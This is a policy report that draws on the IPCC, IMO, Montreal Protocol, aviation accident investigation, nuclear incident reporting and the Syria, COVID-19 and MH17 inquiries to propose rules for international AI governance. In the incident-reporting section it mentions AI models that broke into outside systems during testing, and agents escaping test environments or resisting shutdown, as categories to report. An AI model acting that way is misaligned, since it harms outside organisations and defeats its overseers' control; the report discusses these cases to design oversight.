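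A report on renewable energy published in May 2011, days before governments adopted the policy, showed why it was needed. The press release began with the claim that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century, a figure from one of the most optimistic of 164 scenarios. Sven Teske, who worked for the environmental group Greenpeace, had co-written that scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. He broke no rule, and his scenario may have been sound, but his two roles made the report easy for sceptics to attack. The case also shows that campaign groups need the same rules as companies.

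The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often its committee has removed someone or limited their role. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the WHO, which discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. They recommend the agency's model for the Panel, along with a standing committee and rules on when a member must leave a discussion.

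The Panel should have both published declarations of interest and a committee that reviews them. Publication alone does little if a member can declare shares in a company and then write about it. If the committee works in secret, governments have to trust another group of people they did not choose. The Panel could publish members' employers, research funders, company posts and shareholdings above a set value without revealing their salaries or home addresses. Oweke explains that governments left the Panel to write its own procedures, so it would not need the Assembly's permission.

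### Company staff in government delegations

Rules for experts do not stop a company from speaking through a government. This has been a particular problem at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee included direct business interests in their delegations.

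The New York Times reported in 2021 that the private Virginia company that runs the Marshall Islands' shipping registry had long represented the country at the IMO. When the islands' foreign minister came in 2015 to argue for limits on emissions, he had to insist on taking his own country's seat. The company's interests differed sharply from those of the country, which could disappear under rising seas.

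Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards for the WHO and the UN's food agency, had a similar problem. In *Cracking the Codex* (1993), Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang counted 2,578 participants at its meetings between 1989 and 1991. Industry accounted for 26% of them and public interest groups for 1%.

These figures measure presence rather than influence. Shipping companies employ people who know how engines work, and some governments have nobody else to send. The IMO has also adopted rules that cost the industry money, such as the 2020 limit that cut the permitted sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. That looks like weak capture at worst. But when a shipowner speaks as a country's delegate, other delegates cannot tell whether the position is national or commercial.

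The Dialogue handles this better in one respect, because companies can attend under their own names and have less need to join a government's delegation. But Resolution 79/325 does not restrict whom governments put in their delegations. This lack of restriction will matter more when states start to negotiate the framework that Guterres wants. A simple precaution would be to list every delegate's employer and who paid for their travel. Small states could still bring a company's engineer, and the other participants would know who employed that person.

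### Industry experts under the Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for including companies is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty whose fund gives rich and poor countries equal power. At first it required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, the chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and solvents. Its parties then asked technical panels, with many members from industry, how much further the cuts could go. In 1989 the panels concluded that a cut of at least 95% by 2000 was technically feasible. The next year governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

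In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson attributes much of this success to the way the panels worked. The panels answered narrow technical questions, such as whether a factory could clean circuit boards without a particular solvent. Many of the experts came from companies that used CFCs and needed a replacement before supplies ran out. They also knew one another's processes, so if an engineer claimed that no substitute existed, someone from another firm could reply that his factory was already using one.

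The same system worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Some growers had little to gain from a substitute and wanted to keep using methyl bromide, and experts argued over whether the alternatives were good enough. Developed countries were supposed to phase it out by 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991.

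The treaty and the type of panel were the same in both cases, which suggests that the companies' incentives caused much of the difference. The panels have since required members to disclose their interests, and they publish the disclosures.

### When a company employee is worth having

Supporters of industry members argue that these members have unpublished information, such as which safety tests a model failed or how often agents misbehave inside the company. ICC rightly told the UN that much of the expertise on AI lies in the private sector, but the case for industry members applies only weakly to the present Panel. Members cannot cite a secret result, and an employment contract will usually forbid an employee to reveal one. No member's biography mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. Tadesse's lab builds applications with governments and non-profits,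 so his special knowledge is about using AI rather than training the largest models.

An employee can still be useful without revealing confidential information. She can warn colleagues that a published benchmark no longer measures anything, that a company's explanation of an accident is implausible, or that an academic experiment used a method the industry has abandoned. Without such warnings, the Panel might publish a mistake that any engineer at a large laboratory would have noticed.

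The ozone panels suggest when help from company employees is trustworthy. The question should be technical and narrow, such as how reliably a monitoring tool detects an AI agent that is breaking its instructions. Someone else in the group must know enough to contradict the employee, ideally both a person from a rival company and a person with no company ties. It also helps if the employer has promised in writing not to ask for drafts or punish the employee for unwelcome findings.

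AI companies, like the electronics firms that needed a new solvent, would gain from better ways to control their agents, because customers will not pay for software that attacks other people's systems. But they may oppose liability, mandatory testing or a slower pace of release, like the growers who wanted to keep their pesticide. The Panel could therefore welcome company employees when it studies how agents fail, and have members without company ties write the sections on who should pay for the damage and whether existing rules are strict enough.

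## Incident reporting: how aviation and nuclear bodies get rivals to share failures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revealed in 2026 that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. No UN body could have required them to disclose this. OpenAI also confirmed in September that software built on its models had targeted another website before the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

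Aviation and nuclear power had the same problem decades earlier. In both industries, countries now share information about many failures, even with countries they distrust.

### Why states and companies hide incidents

An organisation that reports a failure risks lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators, while most of the benefit goes to others who avoid the same mistake. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

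In 1976 the United States set up a scheme that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received well over a million reports.

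Governments hide failures too. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country.

The American scheme makes reporting less risky, and the convention makes it a treaty obligation. Aviation's accident investigation rules do some of both.

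### An investigation under Annex 13

Those rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. ICAO's Council adopted them in 1951. In 1962, according to ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), its Assembly urged states to notify the country that had made the aircraft and asked the Council to find ways to use that country's experts. Without this help, a country with few engineers could spend years trying to understand an aircraft designed elsewhere.

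The state where an aircraft crashes must notify the other states involved and lead the investigation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) gives each state a defined part:

| State | Its part in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Where the accident happened | Leads, or delegates to another state or a regional body |
| Where the aircraft's registration, airline, designer or manufacturer is | May send an accredited representative, who sees the wreckage and evidence and joins the deliberations |
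| Any that provides information, facilities or experts on request | May send an accredited representative, possibly with a narrower role |
| Any whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | May send an expert to visit the site and receive facts cleared for release |

The states where the aircraft was designed and built can also bring advisers proposed by the manufacturer, who work under the supervision of their country's representative. The advisers must give all relevant information to the state leading the investigation and may not reveal findings without its consent. These rules let the company's engineers explain how the aircraft works without giving them control of the investigation.

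The only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators must work separately from any court case and normally have to keep cockpit recordings, witness statements and their own draft analysis out of it. ICAO reasons that people may otherwise stop speaking openly to investigators. A national authority can still release the records if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm to this and future investigations.

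A manufacturer can still face criminal charges. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge over its 737 MAX, before Ethiopia had finished investigating a crash of that model.

Before publishing, the lead state sends a draft report to the states that took part in the investigation. They used to have 60 days to comment, but under the July 2024 edition of Annex 13 they have 30 and can get an extension to 60, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). If the lead state rejects a comment, the state that made it can have it printed at the end of the report. The lead state should publish within twelve months if possible, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

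### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. It was the model's second fatal crash in under five months, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Ethiopia led the investigation because the crash happened there, and the United States took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft there.

Both governments had interests to protect, since Ethiopia owns the airline and US officials had certified the aircraft as safe. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to Paris to stay independent of the American manufacturer, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, then appointed its own accredited representative (BEA, 2023).

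Ethiopia began consulting the BEA and its American counterpart, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), on a draft in January 2021. Both asked for more analysis of the crew's performance. Later exchanges did not satisfy them, so they asked Ethiopia to append their comments, according to the French statement quoted in AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*.

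Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022, nearly four years after the crash. The pandemic and the civil war in Tigray contributed to the delay. The report gave the probable cause as MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Africanews (2022) reported that Ethiopia's chief investigator, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough.

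The American NTSB and the French BEA agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash. The NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for such an emergency, and the BEA thought the crew's inadequate actions had played a role even before MCAS activated. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* notes that the Ethiopian report did not discuss the crew's actions.

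Ethiopia and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor gave false readings. Ethiopia attributed them to electrical problems, while the NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane.

Ethiopia linked to an outdated version of the American comments instead of appending them to its report. Four days after the report appeared, the NTSB (2022) therefore took what it called "the unusual step" of publishing the comments itself. The BEA followed a week later. In January 2023 the NTSB published further comments, because Ethiopia had substantively changed the report after the last American review. Among other things, the NTSB objected to a finding about missing MCAS documentation, since Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

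Ethiopia broke the rule on comments, and ICAO could not in practice make it reprint the report. The procedure still guaranteed the Americans access to the evidence and left Ethiopia in control of its own conclusions about an American product. All three agencies accepted the most important finding, including the American agency, even though the finding embarrassed an American manufacturer.

The French comments are especially useful to an outsider because France, home to Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, had no obvious reason to shift attention from Boeing to the pilots. France did have some stake in the MAX, since a French company helps make its engines. With only the Ethiopian and American versions, a reader might have attributed the whole dispute to national pride.

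### How many states finish their investigations

Many states never produce a report for anyone to dispute. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found in its annual safety report that only 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 had completed investigations. That figure counts completed investigations however long they took, so the share finished within twelve months is probably lower.

Completion rates for investigation reports vary widely by region. IATA (2026) puts them at 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics), 78% in North America, 60% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 19% in Africa. These percentages don't measure how honest or thorough the reports were, but they show that states without investigators benefit little from an equal right to investigate.

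Accidents are also rare, with 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) suggests that many states seem to have lost the capacity to investigate them as a result. Searle, IATA's safety director, welcomes amendments to Annex 13 that clarify how states can delegate an investigation or invite independent observers, and hopes they will stop states from using political sensitivities as an excuse.

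### Confidential reports on nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators share most reports of failures out of public view. The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) collects reports on unusual events that matter for safety at nuclear power plants. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run it jointly. Thirty-three countries take part, according to the IAEA's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*. That is roughly the number of countries that operate nuclear power plants.

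According to the IAEA, each country names the people who may submit reports and pass on those from abroad. Regulators, plant operators, manufacturers and researchers can use the reports. The OECD's rules for the system make every report "Restricted" by default, so each national authority decides who else may see it for official purposes. A country can also ask for a report to be "Confidential", which limits the recipients further.

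Confidentiality makes it easier for an operator to admit that a valve failed because a technician skipped a check. Engineers at a similar plant abroad can then inspect their own valves without first establishing that anyone was negligent. The public gets only periodic summaries. The 2015–2017 summary, IAEA/NEA's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, groups the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight.

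Countries reported 342 events in the three years to June 1999 (NEA, 2019), 258 in 2012–2014 (NEA) and 246 in 2015–2017. The yearly average fell from about 114 to 82, although the number of reactors in the world hardly changed. Plants may have become safer, or countries may have become less willing to report. Outsiders cannot tell which from the totals, and they cannot read the reports.

The countries also discuss incidents in person, in addition to filing reports. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes a meeting of 35 participants from 23 countries near Paris in autumn 2025, where representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events. Being candid with a colleague from a rival country about a failure is probably easier in a group that small than in the General Assembly.

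### INES and the Fukushima rating

Countries report the severity of nuclear events to the public on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the NEA introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. The country where an event happens chooses the rating, and the IAEA cannot overrule it.

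Fukushima showed the weakness of this arrangement. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami hit the plant, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4. On 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority publicly put it at level 6. Japan raised its rating to level 5 on 18 March but did not raise it to level 7, which only Chernobyl had also received, until 12 April.

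Nobody could measure the total release of radiation in the first days, and the final rating depended on later estimates, so it would be unfair to conclude that Japan lied. But the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so people had reason to doubt that caution was its only motive. The scale was meant to reassure the public with a simple number, but two governments gave different ratings.

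Self-rating fails if a government denies that anything happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) concluded from the measurements that it had most likely come from the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak nuclear complex is. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. No country accepted responsibility, so none gave the event a rating.

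### What an AI system could copy

| | Annex 13 | IRS | INES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the event | State where the accident happened | Country that reports it | Country where it happened |
| What other states can do | Take part, comment and publish dissent | Read the report and discuss it | Criticise the rating |
| What the public sees | The final report | Summaries of lessons | A level from 0 to 7 |

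Annex 13 is the best model for serious AI incidents because it lets rivals check each other's work. It needs some changes, though, and the nuclear systems suggest a few.

Companies would be more likely to report failures if regulators could not punish them for the report itself. However, this protection could let a reckless laboratory escape punishment by reporting its own failures. Annex 13 mostly avoids this problem by protecting the investigators' copies of records while directing anyone who wants a record to its original source, such as the airline. An AI treaty could likewise protect an engineer's statement to investigators but still let courts demand the company's own logs.

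After an AI incident, governments could circulate a short confidential alert within a day or two and publish a fuller report once companies have fixed the flaw. A public report takes months, and a hospital that uses the affected model needs a warning at once. A full account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment could also help someone else build one that does the same.

Alerts should go to every state at the same time. The IRS can share reports only among its members because they mostly run the same kinds of plant, but every country uses AI, including many that will never train a large model. If 193 governments receive the alerts, some information will leak, so companies will resist including technical details. The first alert could therefore be limited to which system has failed and what its users should switch off. Small states would lose little, and investigators could receive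 the details later under stricter rules.

Neither the company nor its home government should alone decide how serious an incident was. The home government could propose a rating, and any state whose citizens were harmed could publish its own beside it. If Japan and France had published their reasons with their ratings of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, people could have seen how much of the difference came from missing measurements.

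### Where AI incident reporting stands

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as what the system did and how much harm resulted. If people in Brazil and Japan report incidents using the same fields, researchers can compare them. But using the framework is voluntary. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news coverage and so misses failures that no journalist has heard about.

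The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and California has a similar rule for large developers. Neither law gives the government of Kenya or Indonesia the right to see a report about a model that its own hospitals use.

International promises have multiplied, but none has created such a right. In Seoul in 2024, ten governments and the EU listed monitoring AI harms and safety incidents among the steps they might take, according to a statement on the Canadian prime minister's website. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders urged governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to CNA.

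The most specific promise is in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron described the promise as "better sharing of alerts in the event of a serious incident", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signers agreed to strengthen early warnings and notification, including for cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The governments plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers. These could matter more than the other measures, because an employee can report an incident that the company would rather hide.

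The Call sets no deadline for an alert. It is also unclear who would receive one, because the signers have not yet designed the mechanism. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody knows how the signers will enforce their commitments.

Two weeks later, in Bridgetown, Guterres appealed to countries to share lessons from serious incidents, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Lessons are easier to share than alerts because a government can wait for months and leave out the names. They help engineers design the next system but don't help people who are using the faulty one today. States could share these lessons at the Dialogue, even though incident reports are not among its listed topics.

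### What aviation has and AI lacks

Aircraft wreckage is hard to hide, and it stays with the state where it fell. Ethiopia could choose a laboratory in Paris to read the flight recorders because it had them. After an AI incident, the evidence is mostly on the developer's servers. It may be more detailed than a flight recorder's data, since logs can capture every step an agent took. But the company can delete logs or choose which ones to hand over, and it may have updated or withdrawn the model before an investigator asks for it. An AI treaty would need a duty to preserve the logs and the exact version of the model from the moment a serious incident comes to light, with a copy held by someone other than the developer.

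AI incidents also have no obvious state of occurrence. If a Kenyan bank used an American model on servers in Ireland, and the model leaked the records of customers in Uganda, four countries could each claim to lead the investigation or insist that another should. For accidents over the high seas, Annex 13 gives the lead to the country where the aircraft is registered, but AI models have no equivalent registration.

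Giving the lead to the developer's country would be simple, but the United States and China would then lead most serious investigations, and would be investigating their own companies. It would be fairer to let any state that suffered serious harm open an investigation, alone or with others, and to require the developer's country to send a representative and supply the evidence. Ethiopia and the United States had roughly these roles after the Ethiopian Airlines crash in 2019. In an AI case, the developer's country could still refuse to supply the evidence, and a small state would have no wreckage to examine instead.

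Most states would also need help with investigations. Regional investigation bodies, which Annex 13 already allows, might suit Africa and the Caribbean better than dozens of tiny national ones. The UN-supported network for building AI capacity has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM, and some could train or lend investigators. The centres would need their own access to models and evidence, or they would depend on the developer, as METR did at OpenAI.

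Aviation has an agreed definition of an accident: someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or goes missing. The OECD defines an AI incident much more broadly, as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. That could include anything from a biased job rejection to a power cut, and no international body could investigate them all. Governments could start with a short list, such as deaths, major disruption of essential services, and agents that break into outside systems or resist shutdown. They should include near misses in the last group, because when an agent almost escapes, there may be no victim to report it.

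## Investigations that name a responsible party: chemical weapons, the origin of COVID-19 and flight MH17

Unlike aviation accident investigations, which leave blame to others, some international inquiries must make an attribution, an official finding of who was responsible for an event. A state that expects an unwelcome finding can try to end the inquiry, withhold evidence or discredit the investigators. States have done all three in response to inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria, the origin of COVID-19 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

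The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning those weapons, took part in both Syrian inquiries.

| Inquiry | Source of the mandate | Who chose the investigators | Who held the main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN–OPCW mechanism on Syria, 2015–2017 | UN Security Council | UN Secretary-General, with the OPCW's head | Syria, and armed groups that controlled some sites |
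| OPCW team on Syria, from 2018 | Majority vote of OPCW members | OPCW's head | The same |
| WHO–China study of COVID-19, 2021 | WHO's member states | WHO and China, half each | China |
| WHO advisory group, 2021–2025 | WHO's head | WHO, after an open call | China, and other governments with intelligence |
| MH17 criminal investigation, from 2014 | Agreement among five countries | Their police and prosecutors | Separatists, Russia and Ukraine |
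| ICAO case on MH17, 2022–2025 | Chicago Convention | Nobody: elected states judged the case | The parties |

### Syria: a mandate that needed renewing

The Security Council voted unanimously in August 2015 to create the first Syrian inquiry, the Joint Investigative Mechanism (UN News, 2017). It could examine only incidents in which a separate OPCW mission had already found that chemical weapons were probably used. Its three leaders and 23 staff then had to identify the culprits "to the greatest extent feasible" (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, *Fact Sheet*, 2018).

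The mechanism blamed both sides in the war, attributing three attacks in 2014 and 2015 to the Syrian armed forces and two later ones to the Islamic State group. On 26 October 2017 it also held the Syrian government responsible for using the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate two days before that report. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the mechanism closed.

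| Vote in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One-year extension | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One-year extension, proposed by the United States | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Extension with changed methods, written by Russia and tabled by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | 30-day extension, proposed by Japan | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia reasonably objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and lacked a full chain of custody, the record of who held each sample from collection to analysis. According to the UN account of the 16 November meeting, China, Egypt and Bolivia also wanted site visits, and Ethiopia doubted some of the conclusions.

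But a concern for method does not easily explain all three vetoes. Japan's draft asked the Secretary-General to submit proposals on the mechanism's structure and methodology within 20 days. Russia replied that it would accept only an extension that corrected the flaws first, according to the UN (2017).

### The OPCW takes over by majority vote

No state has a veto at the OPCW. At a special session in June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Another 26 abstained, according to McLeish in *Chemical weapons*. The 82 were fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members, but the rules required only two-thirds of those voting for or against.

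Some of the opponents were not allies of Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), India, South Africa and the Philippines voted against, along with Russia, China and Iran. African states voted nine to seven in favour. The 31 sponsors were mostly Western countries and their allies, and none were from Africa or Latin America.

Russia's main objection was now legal. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) argued for Russia that only the Security Council could attribute an attack to a state, and that the OPCW could acquire this power only if its members amended the treaty. The other side had the better legal argument. The treaty lets the members review compliance, and it already requires inspectors to report information that might identify the origin of the weapons used. The new team also makes only findings of fact, and leaves the OPCW's members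 to decide whether a state broke the treaty.

The opponents then contested the budget. In October 2018, 27 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council supported a budget that included the attribution work, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The full membership passed it the next month by 99 to 27. Earlier that year, according to the Dutch defence minister, Dutch intelligence had expelled Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks from nearby.

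### What the OPCW's team found

The team has attributed six attacks to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president until December 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. It attributed a seventh to Islamic State. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights (Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). They had never suspended a member's voting rights before.

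For example, the team's fifth report, from the OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine cylinder that hit a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 and injured at least 35 people. The investigators considered four explanations. Two were versions of the Assad government's claim that its enemies had staged such attacks, one with real casualties and one with actors. The investigators had experts simulate more than 40,000 trajectories for the cylinder and analyse the corrosion inside it. They concluded there were "reasonable grounds" to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it. They named the airbase and the unit but could not establish who gave the order.

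The OPCW's own laboratory checks the seals, splits each sample and sends the parts to two outside laboratories. It adds control samples, some with the relevant chemical and some without, to catch errors by the outside laboratories.

However, the OPCW received the cylinder more than six months after the attack, and its chain of custody starts only then. The link between the cylinder and the cave depends on photographs, videos and witnesses. The team also never visited Kafr Zeita. Assad's government refused it entry to Syria, and when the new government let it in, the area was too difficult to reach and probably had little evidence left. Russia's complaint about custody therefore still has some merit, although its ally, Assad's government, was responsible for part of the problem.

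One of the more damaging accusations against the OPCW came from a former inspector, Brendan Whelan, who objected that its 2019 report on an attack in the city of Douma omitted a meeting at which toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, a partisan account that supports him, adds that the attribution team later consulted a different toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. This disagreement does not show that anyone staged the attack, but the OPCW could have printed the first opinion with its reasons for rejecting it, as Annex 13 requires for states' comments on an air crash report.

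Syria's new government has given the OPCW access to the country and more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad had never declared (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights that July. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the council adopted it by consensus (Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*).

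The hidden weapons prove that Assad's declarations were false, but not who carried out each attack. The team's evidence also did not persuade the government that the team had accused. Assad's opponents, who had blamed him all along, replaced that government.

### COVID-19: the host country as co-author

A finding that the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory would have implicated China, even though the inquiries did not set out to accuse a state. In May 2020 WHO's members asked it to find the animal source of the virus. WHO agreed terms with China for a joint study by 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts, who worked together in Wuhan in early 2021. One of the foreign experts, Peter Daszak, ran an organisation that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so he was helping to judge a former partner.

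The joint report concluded that the virus had most likely passed from a bat or other animal to people through an intermediate host. It called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", according to Fortune (2021). Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's head, responded that the assessment had not been extensive enough, and called for more timely and complete data. One of the foreign experts, Dominic Dwyer, had already said that the team asked China for raw data on 174 early cases and received only a summary.

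The wording on the laboratory theory was partly negotiated. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, told Danish television that August that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. By then, China had rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included laboratory audits.

WHO set up a more independent group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. It had 27 members from many countries, and China's government had no right to approve its text. In its June 2025 report, the group concluded that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that certainty requires more data, according to *COVID’s origins*, a Nature article by 23 of its original members. Tedros said all hypotheses remained open (WHO (2025)). One member had resigned and three others had asked WHO to remove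 their names, according to Global News.

WHO is still asking China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories (MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025)). WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus also asked other governments that have investigated the origin to share what they know.

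The report satisfied neither side. China's health commission rejected part of it and alleged manipulation by "certain countries and individuals", according to Chinese state media outlet CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The commission also maintained that the group had concluded nothing contrary to the 2021 study. That is true of the animal theory, but the 2021 study called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", while the group said "we cannot rule it out", a much weaker judgement. In Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025), Matt Ridley, co-author of a book on the virus's origin, called the report "all but useless". The White House had endorsed the laboratory theory two months before the report appeared.

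Replacing a joint team with an independent one made the conclusions more honest about what nobody knew. It did not produce the missing records.

### Flight MH17: investigators from the victims' countries

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting government forces. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. The Security Council unanimously called for an independent international investigation.

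The Netherlands led two investigations into the downing of flight MH17. Ukraine delegated the technical inquiry to the Dutch Safety Board, which identified the type of missile but did not assign blame. Police and prosecutors from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine ran the criminal investigation together. They concluded that the missile launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade.

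In July 2015 Malaysia asked the Security Council to create an international tribunal for the suspects. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the proposal. A Dutch court tried four men instead. In 2022 it convicted three in their absence and acquitted the fourth.

Separatists controlled the crash site, and investigators had to wait months to recover most of the wreckage. But they had evidence that Russia could not withhold, including intercepted phone calls, photographs of the launcher on the road, and metal fragments from the bodies of the cockpit crew. Russia told the Dutch Safety Board that it had not kept its raw radar recordings, then presented some in 2016.

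Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council over flight MH17 in 2022, citing a rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Russia withdrew from the case in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine. In May 2025 the Council agreed that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law" (ICAO). This was the first time it had upheld one state's complaint against another on the merits.

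Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It disputes the Council's jurisdiction, reading of the law, findings of fact and procedure, according to the Associated Press's *Russia appeals global aviation agency’s decision blaming it for downing MH17* (2025). Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports Russia's complaint that the Council relied on an investigation led by "an interested party" and on evidence fabricated by Ukraine.

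The Netherlands was an interested party, since it had lost more citizens than any other country. Ukraine was an even more awkward choice, because it had Buk missiles of its own and was at war with the separatists. But the Dutch Safety Board also criticised Ukraine for leaving its airspace open, and the Dutch judges acquitted a defendant whom the prosecutors wanted to convict. They would probably have done neither if they had decided on the answer in advance. The ICAO Council is more open to criticism, because its members are diplomats and it had no investigators of its own, but the appeal at least puts the case before judges.

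### Does a majority vote make an inquiry more impartial?

Moving the Syrian mandate to the OPCW allowed the investigation to continue. Without the move, the OPCW could have established that later attacks took place but not who carried them out. The move also shifted Russia's objections from the investigators' methods to their right to investigate, and it drew opposition from new countries such as India and South Africa.

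The 2018 mandate did not make the investigators more or less impartial. Both Syrian inquiries blamed Islamic State as well as the government, so neither body simply served the Western states that supported it. The mandate's weakness was its scope, because it gave the OPCW a standing duty to identify culprits in one country when most of the sponsors had already decided who was guilty. For attacks elsewhere, the OPCW can help identify the culprits only if the country where the attack happened asks. A majority that creates an inquiry for one suspect will look partial even if the investigators are impartial.

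Better methods won over some undecided governments. Kazakhstan abstained on the first draft to extend the UN–OPCW mechanism in October 2017 but supported the next two, from the United States and Japan, after their sponsors took account of its concerns. Egypt abstained on the American draft in November and voted for Japan's the next day because Japan's offered a chance to improve the mechanism's methods. At the OPCW, 24 states opposed the attribution mandate in 2018, but only 15 opposed Syria's suspension in 2021, after the attribution team published two reports. The two votes were on different questions, so the reports may not explain the drop in opposition.

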